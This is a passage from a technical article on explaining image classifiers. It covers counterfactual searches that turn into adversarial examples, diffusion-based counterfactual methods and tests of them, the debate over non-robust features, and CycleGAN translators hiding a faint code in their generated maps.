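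Robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so few developers deploy them. If an auditor trains a robust version of a deployed classifier and explains that instead, the explanation describes a different model, as it does after retraining on masked inputs, and the two models may rely on different features. If only the robust version used watermarks, for example, the auditor would report a fault that the deployed classifier does not have.

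### Distance measured inside the network

Elliott and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and change the distance. A deep network passes its input through many layers, and a well-aimed change can grow exponentially on the way. They therefore penalize changes to the activations along the way:

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

C_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. Researchers call the middle term a *perceptual* loss. In most of their tests, Elliott and colleagues explained a VGG19 network, with T set to −2, λ′ to 10,000 and λ to 1. The search takes a photograph and the frozen classifier, with no target class, and returns a slightly changed photograph that the classifier labels differently.

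People still cannot see the change, but it is concentrated on the object. Elliott and colleagues therefore turn it into a heatmap by squaring the changes, averaging them over the three color channels and blurring the result. In one example, the map highlights a butterfly but not the flowers around it. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the highlighting spread to other objects and textured areas and then mostly vanished. This shows that the map depends on what the network has learned.

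Elliott and colleagues measured how well these heatmaps locate objects, but did not report flip rates or realism scores in their main results. In the pointing game on the PASCAL photographs, the heatmaps were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 69.6% for always choosing the center. Without the perceptual term, they were right 81.2% of the time. So even an ordinary adversarial perturbation tends to be strongest on the object, and it contains some information about where the classifier's evidence lies, although it looks like noise.

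The result fails as a counterfactual, though, because a heatmap can show that the butterfly mattered but not what about it would have to be different. Elliott and colleagues attribute the invisibility to the effect in the linear scorer, where many tiny changes add up. Their penalty limits how much a change grows from layer to layer but does not remove this effect.

### Searching through an image generator

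A *diffusion model* is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from photographs. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use one as a filter in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, minimizes

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

F(x′) is the filtered image, which the program produces by adding some noise to x′ and having the diffusion model remove it. L is the classifier's loss for the target class y′. The filter tends to remove faint patterns, so the search has to make changes that survive it. The search is a standard attack that runs for 50 steps and does not change the weights of the classifier or the diffusion model. For small photographs of faces, the filter uses only the first 5 of 50 noise levels, to avoid changing the person.

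A second stage limits the edit to one area. The program compares the first stage's result with the original, marks the pixels that changed most, and widens the marked area slightly. The diffusion model then redraws this area while the program restores the original pixels everywhere else.

On the CelebA face photographs, ACE flipped a classifier's answer on whether the person was smiling in 99.86% of cases, with an FID of 1.27. DiME, an earlier method that uses the classifier's gradient to steer the diffusion model as it generates the image, had an FID of 3.17. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that FID is biased here, because the counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the original photographs. Compared with other photographs instead, the counterfactuals had closer scores, 3.97 for ACE and 4.89 for DiME. ACE succeeded less often on ImageNet, where, depending on the distance used, it changed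 the classifier's answer between zebra and sorrel horse for 47% to 81% of pictures, and between two breeds of cat for 85% to 97%.

Augustin and colleagues also steer a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient. The search adds half of the full amount of noise to a photograph and removes it step by step. Each step moves the image toward a higher probability for the target class and a smaller sum of absolute changes from the original. The diffusion model has no information about the classes, so any feature of the target class has to come from the classifier.

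This did not work with an ordinary classifier. When Swin guided the process, a picture of a ladybug hardly changed, but Swin classified it as a weevil with probability 0.99. The result resembled an adversarial example even though the program gave the classifier a denoised image at every step, so a good generator was not enough to prevent the problem.

Augustin and colleagues solved this by bringing in a robust classifier as a helper. At each step they compute the gradient v of the classifier they want to explain and the gradient w of the robust one. If w lies within 30° of v, they use w. If not, they rotate it toward v until the angle is 30°. The resulting direction of length 1 is

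cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. A small step in this direction still raises the explained classifier's probability for the target, and the pictures now show recognizable features of the target class.

The published scores do not measure the effect of this step, however, because Augustin and colleagues compared methods on a robust classifier, which needs no helper. Their method reached an average probability of 0.932 and an FID of 17.6. It made larger changes than the direct search of Boreiko and colleagues, with a sum of absolute changes of 12,799 against 5,139. In a study, 20 participants judged 62.0% of its changes meaningful, against 48.4% for the direct search and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method adapted to the task. Blended Diffusion had the highest share of images that participants found realistic, 52.2% against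 34.7% for the new method, so an image can look real without showing a meaningful change.

Other methods do not use a robust helper model. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search over the compact codes that a generator turns into images, so every candidate comes from the generator. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, use a heatmap method to find the essential region and prune the classifier's gradient accordingly. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only inside a predefined region. Restricting the region makes an edit easier to interpret, but the edit can still contain a faint adversarial pattern.

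### Tests of whether the visible edit caused the flip

A generator creates a new risk, because a search could add a convincing smile to a face and, in the same pixels, a faint pattern that the classifier is sensitive to. If the pattern flips the label, a person will still attribute the change to the smile. The method with the robust helper could produce such a result. When the two gradients are more than 30° apart, each step has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's own gradient, which led to the invisible change to the ladybug, and 0.5 along a direction from the robust model. The recognizable features could come mainly from the robust model while the rest of the change flips the label. Augustin and colleagues do not separate the two contributions.

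The results for ACE include some partial checks. Restoring the pixels outside the marked area barely affected the flip rate, so faint changes elsewhere were not necessary. Jeanneret and colleagues also ran the finished image through the full diffusion model instead of the shortened version used in the search. Without the second stage, the flip rate for smiles fell from 99.97% to 93.37%. Most flips survived a different round of noise and denoising, but about one in fifteen seems to have depended on the exact filter. This is a mild test, since the search had optimized the image to survive a very similar filter. Saving the image as a compressed file or adding fresh noise would take little computation and be a more independent test, but neither is among their main tests.

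*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a related measure called COUT. To compute it, a program copies the changed pixels into the original image a few at a time, starting with the largest changes, and records the scores of both classes. COUT is high if the target class overtakes the original class early. With the same distance, ACE scored 0.78 for smiles and −0.45 for zebras and sorrel horses, so in the second case the largest changes did little to establish the new class. A high COUT does not rule out an adversarial example, because the most changed pixels may also contain a pattern peculiar to the classifier.

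Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, test this possibility more directly. They train a second network, from different random starting weights, to reproduce the explained classifier's answers, then check whether each counterfactual also changes the second network's answer. A pattern that exploits one network's particular weights should usually affect only that network, while a real smile should affect both.

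The table gives the percentage of attempts that flipped the explained classifier, and then the percentage of those flips that carried over to the copy. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME, and SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method. In two of the tasks, Bender and colleagues had given the photographs a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling.

| Task and classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
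|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 92 / 64.1 | 75 / 52.3 | 51 / 80.4 | 91 / 97.8 |
| Smile with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 34 / 55.9 | 94 / 100 |
| Smile with copyright tag, vision transformer | 90 / 15.6 | 75 / 10.7 | 59 / 54.6 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Tumor in tissue samples, ResNet-18 | 93 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 53 / 100 |

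The flip rate alone would be badly misleading. DiME flipped 88.5% of the tagged photographs on the ResNet-18, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over, or about 11% of all attempts. The same method did well on the plain smile task. A method that works on one classifier may therefore fail on another.

Bender and colleagues attribute these adversarial examples to small irregularities in a classifier's output, which occur even among realistic images. A generator keeps the search among such images but does not stop it from using the irregularities. Their method, SCE, therefore takes its gradients from a smoother copy of the classifier, trained on attacked and blended images and given gentler internal functions. The search stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. In tests on an artificial dataset of squares on plain backgrounds, SCE needed both its diffusion model and the smoothing.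 The full method flipped the prediction for every image, and 96.1% of the flips carried over. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5% of the images, and 41.4% of those flips carried over. Without the smoothing, it flipped only 2% of the images.

The comparison probably favors SCE, which searches on one copy of the classifier and is then tested on another. A counterfactual that carries over to another copy could still depend on a faint pattern rather than a visible change, since adversarial examples often work on several networks trained on similar data. A failure to carry over is also ambiguous, since it might reflect a real peculiarity of the explained classifier that the copy did not inherit. Whether such a peculiarity belongs in an explanation is a philosophical question, but a user who takes the visible edit as the reason would be wrong either way.

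In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) repeated this kind of test and counted the share of all attempts that flipped both networks. On blond hair, DiME scored 20%, FastDiME 12%, ACE 26.5% and SCE 92%. The earlier figures imply about 59% for DiME and 41% for ACE, but the two experiments used different classifiers. In the 2026 experiment, 98% of the training photographs followed a false link between gender and hair color. DiME, FastDiME and ACE all scored between 10% and 12% for a classifier built on OpenCLIP, a large general-purpose image model.

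Bender and Morik's alternative avoids gradient search altogether. A large image model turns the photograph into a list of numbers z, and they divide the space of such lists into directions v, each meant to correspond to one property. They fit a linear score w·z to the classifier's outputs, then move along one direction by the amount that reverses the score:

z′ = z − 2 · (w·z)/(w·v) · v

For example, if the score w·z is 3 and w·v is 0.5, moving z 12 units against v gives z′, whose score is −3. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture. This method scored 49% on the OpenCLIP classifier and 42% on the ResNet-18. It produced about 12 images per second, while ACE needed more than a minute for one. It did far better than the gradient methods on OpenCLIP but still failed in half of all attempts.

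### Tests by repair and by real changes

A counterfactual that reveals what a classifier relies on should help people repair the classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an edit that changed a classifier's label for a face from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark more opaque. The study calls this a false counterfactual because the mouth did not change. The edit is still very useful as an explanation, since it suggests that the classifier uses the watermark.

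Bender and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user with access to the right answers check each edit, then retraining the classifier on the corrections. For the tagged photographs and the ResNet-18, retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE and 3.0% for DiME. The three methods rank in the same order by the share of flips that carried over.

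On blond hair, Bender and Morik report that SCE closed 23.4% of the gap to perfect accuracy, ACE 19.9% and DiME 18.3%. These results are much closer together than the methods' scores for flipping both networks, which were 92%, 26.5% and 20%. The retraining procedure may explain part of this, because it puts an edited image back into the training set with its original label whenever the true feature has not changed. An image with an invisible adversarial pattern also meets this condition, so retraining on it resembles adversarial training and could improve the classifier without anyone learning what was wrong with it.

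Another option is to edit the image without using the classifier under study, so that the edit cannot be fitted to that classifier's weak spots. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, train a generator that changes a named property of an X-ray, such as the patient's age or the direction of the beam, while trying to preserve the rest. They report that these images can help detect and correct a medical classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

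Changing one property may still alter others. When the beam direction was changed, a separate classifier confirmed the new direction in 99.6% of cases, but its reading of fluid around the lungs matched the original status in only 72.6%. Some of that shortfall may be that classifier's own error. The approach also requires someone to name the property first, so it is better suited to testing a suspected property than to finding an unexpected one.

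Jeanneret and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a counterfactual search to form hypotheses about the classifier, then testing them with photographs. Many of their counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown. They photographed a person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. No generator produced or edited these photographs, so none could have hidden a pattern in them. However, the photographs cover only a few people, and most properties of a photograph are harder to change than a facial expression.

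## Whether an artifact is a fault in the explanation or a fact about the model

The marks in the sky were misleading, but they did stop GoogLeNet from recognizing the picture of the pole. Researchers disagree about whether such a result is a bad explanation or an accurate one that people cannot interpret.

One argument holds that an artifact is an accurate explanation because it moves the model's output, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what moves the output. By this argument, a method that smooths artifacts away makes the model look more sensible than it is. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reach this conclusion in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They argue that a model may rely entirely on patterns that mean nothing to people, and that a faithful method should then return those patterns. A method biased toward human expectations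 may convince users that the model works as intended.

The first premise can be challenged. A pattern that would change the output if someone added it does not have to resemble anything the network used on the original photograph. In the linear scorer it does, because the faint perturbation follows the weights and the same weights produced the original score. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, because its slopes differ from one input to the next.

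Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts explain part of a network's behavior, but they chose to describe its normal operation, where artifacts almost never occur. Their measure of faithfulness, average prediction error, allows this choice because an average depends on which inputs it includes. Suppose the rule "the classifier answers 'cup' whenever the photograph shows a cup" fails for 5% of ordinary cup photographs and for every one with an adversarial pattern. The rule's error is about 5% if one cup photograph in a million has such a pattern, but 52.5% if an attacker adds one to half of them.

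This position also has a weakness. The swirls on the cup's rim almost never occur in real photographs, but the sensitivity they exploit may still contribute to the network's answers for ordinary cups. Only experiments can show whether it does. If it does, an explanation of normal behavior that leaves it out is incomplete.

### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar argument about counterfactuals. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that searching for a counterfactual is formally equivalent to searching for an adversarial example. They ask why the result helps a loan applicant but is baffling when the input is a photograph. Wachter and colleagues had attributed the difference to unsuitable distance measures and to adversarial images not coming from a "possible world." Browne and Swift reject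 both answers. Single-pixel attacks often succeed, and their changes are sparse and visible but still explain nothing. Researchers have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, which counts against the "possible world" answer.

Browne and Swift conclude that income and pixel values differ in meaning. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing in particular, even though both are mathematically just entries in a list. On this view, the search works correctly but lacks meaningful quantities to change. They imagine finding these inside the network. For example, an image might be labeled "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, when 0.87 would have changed the label to "car." They acknowledge that few neurons are so easy to interpret. Researchers found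 one that responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks that the list is incomplete and gives counterexamples. Some researchers have built adversarial examples for tables by changing features that experts consider irrelevant. Others have produced understandable counterfactuals for images without first finding meaningful units in the network. Freiesleben also imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets has a clear meaning, and changing it is still a trick. (A bank that discovered this trick would also have learned something important about its model, so the example does not separate tricks from explanations very cleanly.)

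His own argument starts from a perfect classifier, one that gives the true label to every input that has one. A counterfactual search on a picture of a 3 would still return something, perhaps a 9 that looks much like the 3. But nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples, and the two concepts cannot be the same. Freiesleben defines them as follows:

- **Counterfactual:** an input c with f(c) ≠ f(x), for which the distance d(c, x) is as small as possible.
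- **Adversarial input:** an input a with f(a) ≠ f(x) and d(a, x) < ε, to which the classifier also gives the wrong label.

Only the counterfactual has to be the closest to the original input. Two changed versions of a loan application might both succeed and differ only in that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender. Someone shown only that version would wrongly think gender had mattered.

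Freiesleben also explains why searches on images tend to return adversarial inputs. The training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

The perfect classifier shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, but for real classifiers one image can be both. This happens if the invisible change to the linear scorer's photograph goes just far enough to change the label. The result is a counterfactual because it is the closest image with a different label, and an adversarial example because that label is wrong. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how far apart the results of counterfactual and adversarial methods can be,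 and checked them on real data.

Freiesleben's test also needs a true label, which he admits may be unknown or expensive to get. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank or a court uses a model to make a decision, there is no independent truth to compare the decision with. Where a true label exists, it can show that the classifier is wrong about the edited image, but not whether the edit reveals how the classifier handled the original. Freiesleben also notes that an engineer looking for bugs may want exactly those counterfactuals that the model gets wrong.

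He doubts that a better distance measure would remove the problem. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as close. He suspects that classifiers have not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

### Training on the adversarial signal alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested what classifiers learn. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. For example, a feature with an average of 0.5 is robust if the attacker can lower that average by at most 0.2.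 It is useful but *non-robust* if the attacker can lower the average by 0.8, because the feature then indicates the wrong class on average.

Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so if photographs contain useful non-robust features, classifiers should learn them, and an adversarial perturbation may work by changing them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and chose a wrong target class for most of its training images. They changed each image slightly so that the network would assign it to the target class, then relabeled it with that class. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they limited the change to a straight-line distance of 0.5, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels per color value if spread evenly. A person looking at the new training set would see ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

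They then trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on untouched photographs with their true labels. In one version, the program chose the target class at random. In another, it always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog." Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet categories into nine larger classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
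|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The other column is harder to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 categories it covers are dogs. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that had learned what dogs look like from this training set would call every dog a frog. The classifier could get normal photographs right only by using the faint signal, and it classified 43.7% of them correctly. The signal therefore reflects patterns that people do not see but that occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their classes.

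Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that favor natural-looking explanations hide features the model uses, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to filter out artifacts. As long as models rely on such features, they say, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people, so the remedy has to come from training. They built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy, which fell to 48.2% when an attacker could change each image by a distance of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% under the same attack.

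Non-robust features may also explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the altered images, as one would expect if the networks had learned similar non-robust features.

### Replies and later experiments

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) proposed that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features that the new classifiers could learn from. When the targets were random, it attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. The traces are a less convincing explanation for the version with fixed targets, where the much stronger visible features point to the wrong class.

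In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not come from patterns in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them does not learn to recognize normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. An unreadable explanation could therefore reflect a real pattern in the photographs or an accident of one network, and people cannot tell which by looking at it.

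Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful for kinds of learning other than supervised learning. They built training sets containing only these features and divided each method's accuracy with them by its accuracy with the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio was 0.645 for ordinary supervised training but only 0.141 for a diffusion model. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is good evidence that non-robust features reveal little about what objects are really like, but an explanation of a supervised classifier should still include them, since that is the kind of model that uses them.

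*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these strange-looking features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a better display might make part of the signal readable.

### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for evidence that a classifier can use but people can't read, without adding anything to the visible pixels. Their program started with a whole CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, replacing it with an average value. They kept the last 5% of pixels left unmasked, about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 classified these subsets correctly 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for whole images, and was slightly more confident on average. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%. Four people classifying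 a sample of the selected subsets were right 19.2% of the time.

On ImageNet, the results were sometimes easier to interpret. For a pizza, the surviving pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a panda they included bamboo. For a traffic light, they were in the sky, much like the marks in the pole's mask.

These results show that the classifiers give confident answers for nearly empty pictures, but not that the same pixels determined the classification when the whole image was present, because a picture that is 95% blank is far from anything in the training data. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the remaining pixels of the training images and tested them on the remaining pixels of the test images. Because the new networks did about as well as networks trained on whole images, Carter and colleagues concluded that the remaining pixels contain real statistical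 patterns of the dataset.

Their figures also allow a different reading:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. A ResNet20 reaches 92.5% when trained on whole images, but 94.9% when trained on only 5% of each image's pixels, chosen by a ResNet18. The choice of pixels probably encodes the ResNet18's answer, though nobody intended it to. Two other results fit this explanation. A second ResNet18, trained on whole images, correctly classified only 25.8% of the images reduced to the first one's chosen pixels. New networks trained on these reduced images scored between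 21% and 42% on whole images. Carter and colleagues attribute the second result to whole images being unlike the training data, which may also be part of the reason.

The controls with random pixels avoid this problem, because no network chose the pixels. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on a random 10% of each image reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for a network trained and tested on whole images. Sparse pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the class. But the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is better evidence that classifiers can use invisible patterns in normal photographs, because it tests them on normal photographs.

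### Stating which inputs an explanation covers

The swirls on the cup are evidence that GoogLeNet fails when a program alters the rim in that particular way, but not that it recognized the original cup by its rim. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these two claims. An explanation should therefore state which inputs it covers, including the kind of images, the changes allowed and whatever replaces deleted pixels. Someone defending a system against attackers needs to know about artifacts that would almost never occur by chance, while explaining why a classifier labels ordinary photographs as it does requires evidence from ordinary photographs.

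Some patterns that people cannot recognize occur in ordinary photographs and help determine the model's answers, so limiting an explanation to such photographs does not justify removing everything unrecognizable from it. If a method smooths these patterns away, its users should know that the explanation covers only the part of the model's behavior that depends on patterns people can recognize.

Explanations with clear terms need the same care. Freiesleben describes an applicant who learns that she would have received a loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. This is true of the model for the application she submitted. But by the time she has earned the raise and paid off an existing loan, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age or use a different model.

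## Hidden signals in images rewritten by a network

Mask and counterfactual searches usually change an image while the classifier stays fixed. Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN in 2017 to translate images, such as turning horses into zebras. It trains two networks together instead, and each has to work with the other's output. CycleGAN provides a well-documented case of a hidden code, and several methods for explaining medical classifiers use the same design.

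### Two translators and a round trip

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and the other, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y). The photographs are not matched to maps of the same place in the training data, so training relies on two conditions.

The first is realism. For each kind of image, a third network called a *discriminator* learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and training adjusts the translators until their output passes as real. F could meet this condition by drawing a convincing map of the wrong town. The second condition, the *cycle-consistency loss*, ties each map to its photograph:

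average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. A photograph that F turns into a map and G turns back should come out unchanged, and so should a map that G turns into a photograph and F turns back. This requirement is meant to make F draw the roads and buildings where they really are, because G needs them to restore the photograph.

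However, a map contains much less information than a photograph. It may show a white roof and a brown roof as the same gray block, and it leaves out most trees, so one map fits a vast number of photographs. Having equally many of each in the training set does not help, since the translators have to handle any photograph. Suppose x₁ and x₂ differ only in some dots on a roof, and F draws the same map y for both. G then returns the same photograph both times, and its two errors satisfy

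‖G(y) − x₁‖₁ + ‖G(y) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁

Training cannot get below this limit while the two maps are identical. If F adds a faint mark to one of them, the limit disappears. The discriminator should reject such marks, but this is difficult. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the discriminator never receives a real and a generated image of the same content to compare.

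### What the maps contained

Chu and colleagues noticed the problem when they passed a new photograph, showing a white roof with a pattern of black dots, through both networks. The roof was plain gray on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the same places in the reconstructed photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, a fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

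They then added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of about 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise of about the same strength did little damage when it varied smoothly from pixel to pixel. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained signal.

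A signal this faint can carry a lot of data. A color map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the map can hold 196,608 × log₂ 3 ≈ 312,000 bits, or 39 kilobytes. That is roughly the size of a good JPEG of a photograph with the same dimensions.

The smooth noise is weaker evidence than the rest because it was too faint to disturb the visible roads and buildings, so it cannot show how much G relied on them. Bashkirova and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained a CycleGAN to turn video game scenes into colored label maps, with one color for buildings, another for trees and so on. The network labeled a car as part building and part tree, but translating the map back into a scene restored the car perfectly. Since the visible labels were wrong, the information needed to restore the car must have come from somewhere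 else.

To study how the code works, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a grassy field at one of two places and recorded how the map changed each time. Each change extended far beyond the tree, although G could restore the tree from the nearby pixels alone. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees, so the code is nearly additive, at least for small edits to one picture. When they added one change to the map of a different place, the tree did not always appear, so the code also depends on its surroundings.

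### Training as an attack

In their last experiment, Chu and colleagues chose a photograph x* and searched for a map that G would turn into it:

y* = the map y that minimizes ‖G(y) − x*‖

The search started from a real map of a different place. It succeeded from almost any starting map, and the result looked the same as that map to a person. This is an adversarial attack whose target is a whole photograph instead of a class label.

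The cycle-consistency loss has nearly the same form as the attack's objective. The attack adjusts one map until G returns the desired photograph, while CycleGAN training adjusts the weights of F so that every map F produces has this effect. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the training as a continual attack on G. Since gradient descent can find such maps, they consider it nearly certain that F learns to produce them during training.

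In an ordinary attack, the target network does not change. Here training also adjusts G, and the loss falls further if G becomes more sensitive to F's signals. Chu and colleagues describe G as cooperating in the attack, because fainter changes were enough as training went on.

A decoder can be extremely sensitive to a code and still seem normal on everyday images. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) shows this with a hand-designed decoder, a single linear layer that leaves natural images unchanged but turns specially prepared ones into pictures of something else. Testing a decoder only on ordinary images would therefore not reveal this sensitivity.

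### Adding noise and comparing pictures

The obvious remedy is to damage the hidden signal during training. Bashkirova and colleagues add random noise δ to the generated map before G receives it, so the loss for photographs becomes

average of ‖G(F(x) + δ) − x‖₁

If the noise is about as strong as the code, G can no longer decode it, and F gains nothing by encoding it. The noise was set to the lowest level at which details that a map should not preserve, such as road texture, disappeared from the reconstruction. For the game scenes and the aerial photographs, this was a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels.

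Bashkirova and colleagues' other remedy is a *guess discriminator*, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to guess which one is the reconstruction. It is less obvious why this should discourage a hidden code, since a perfect reconstruction would also fool the discriminator, but they argue that comparing two pictures of the same content makes hidden information easier to detect.

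Bashkirova and colleagues say that there is no direct way to measure how much information an image hides, because nobody can separate the hidden signal from the rest of the image. They rely instead on the fact that a real label map contains only a few colors. They change every pixel of a generated map to the nearest allowed color, which should erase a faint signal, and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. They also measure how much noise changes the reconstruction, summed over noise levels from 0 to 0.2. The table gives both measures, and lower is better. UNIT and MUNIT are two other translators they tested, with a cycle-consistency loss added to MUNIT.

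| Method | Game scenes: extra error after color rounding | Game scenes: sensitivity to noise | Aerial photographs: extra error after color rounding | Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 361.5 | 19.6 | 528.2 |
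| MUNIT | 2.5 | 245.0 | 21.4 | 687.3 |

Both remedies reduced the extra error substantially, but sensitivity to noise hardly fell for the aerial photographs. Part of the improvement may have come from giving the cycle-consistency loss less weight than in the plain CycleGAN, which Bashkirova and colleagues did in most of these runs. A lower weight by itself reduces the reward for hiding information. However, the run with noise on aerial photographs kept the original weights, and its extra error still fell from 21.8 to 12.3, so noise probably does help.

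A network that translates poorly can also do well on the rounding test. UNIT scored better than either remedy on the game scenes, but its label maps had an average per-class accuracy of only 7.5%, compared with 22.6% for the plain CycleGAN. The remedies raised CycleGAN's accuracy slightly, to about 24%. A network trained on matching pairs reached 40.4%.

The remedies make mistakes visible. The training scenes contained no white and green truck. When one appeared in a test, the network with the guess discriminator labeled the white part as building and the green part as vegetation. Its reconstruction only roughly resembled the truck, so anyone comparing the pictures could tell that something had gone wrong. This network still hid some information about road markings.

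A network may hide a code even when neither kind of image contains less information than the other and no code is needed. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this by translating pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another in the same poses and settings, so that each picture had exactly one counterpart. The plain CycleGAN (6.5) was more sensitive to noise than the version with the noise remedy (1.1) or the one with the guess discriminator (2.4). They take this as evidence of a hidden code, but they report no color-rounding test for these pictures, and a network can be sensitive to noise without reading a code.

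### Giving the surplus information its own channel

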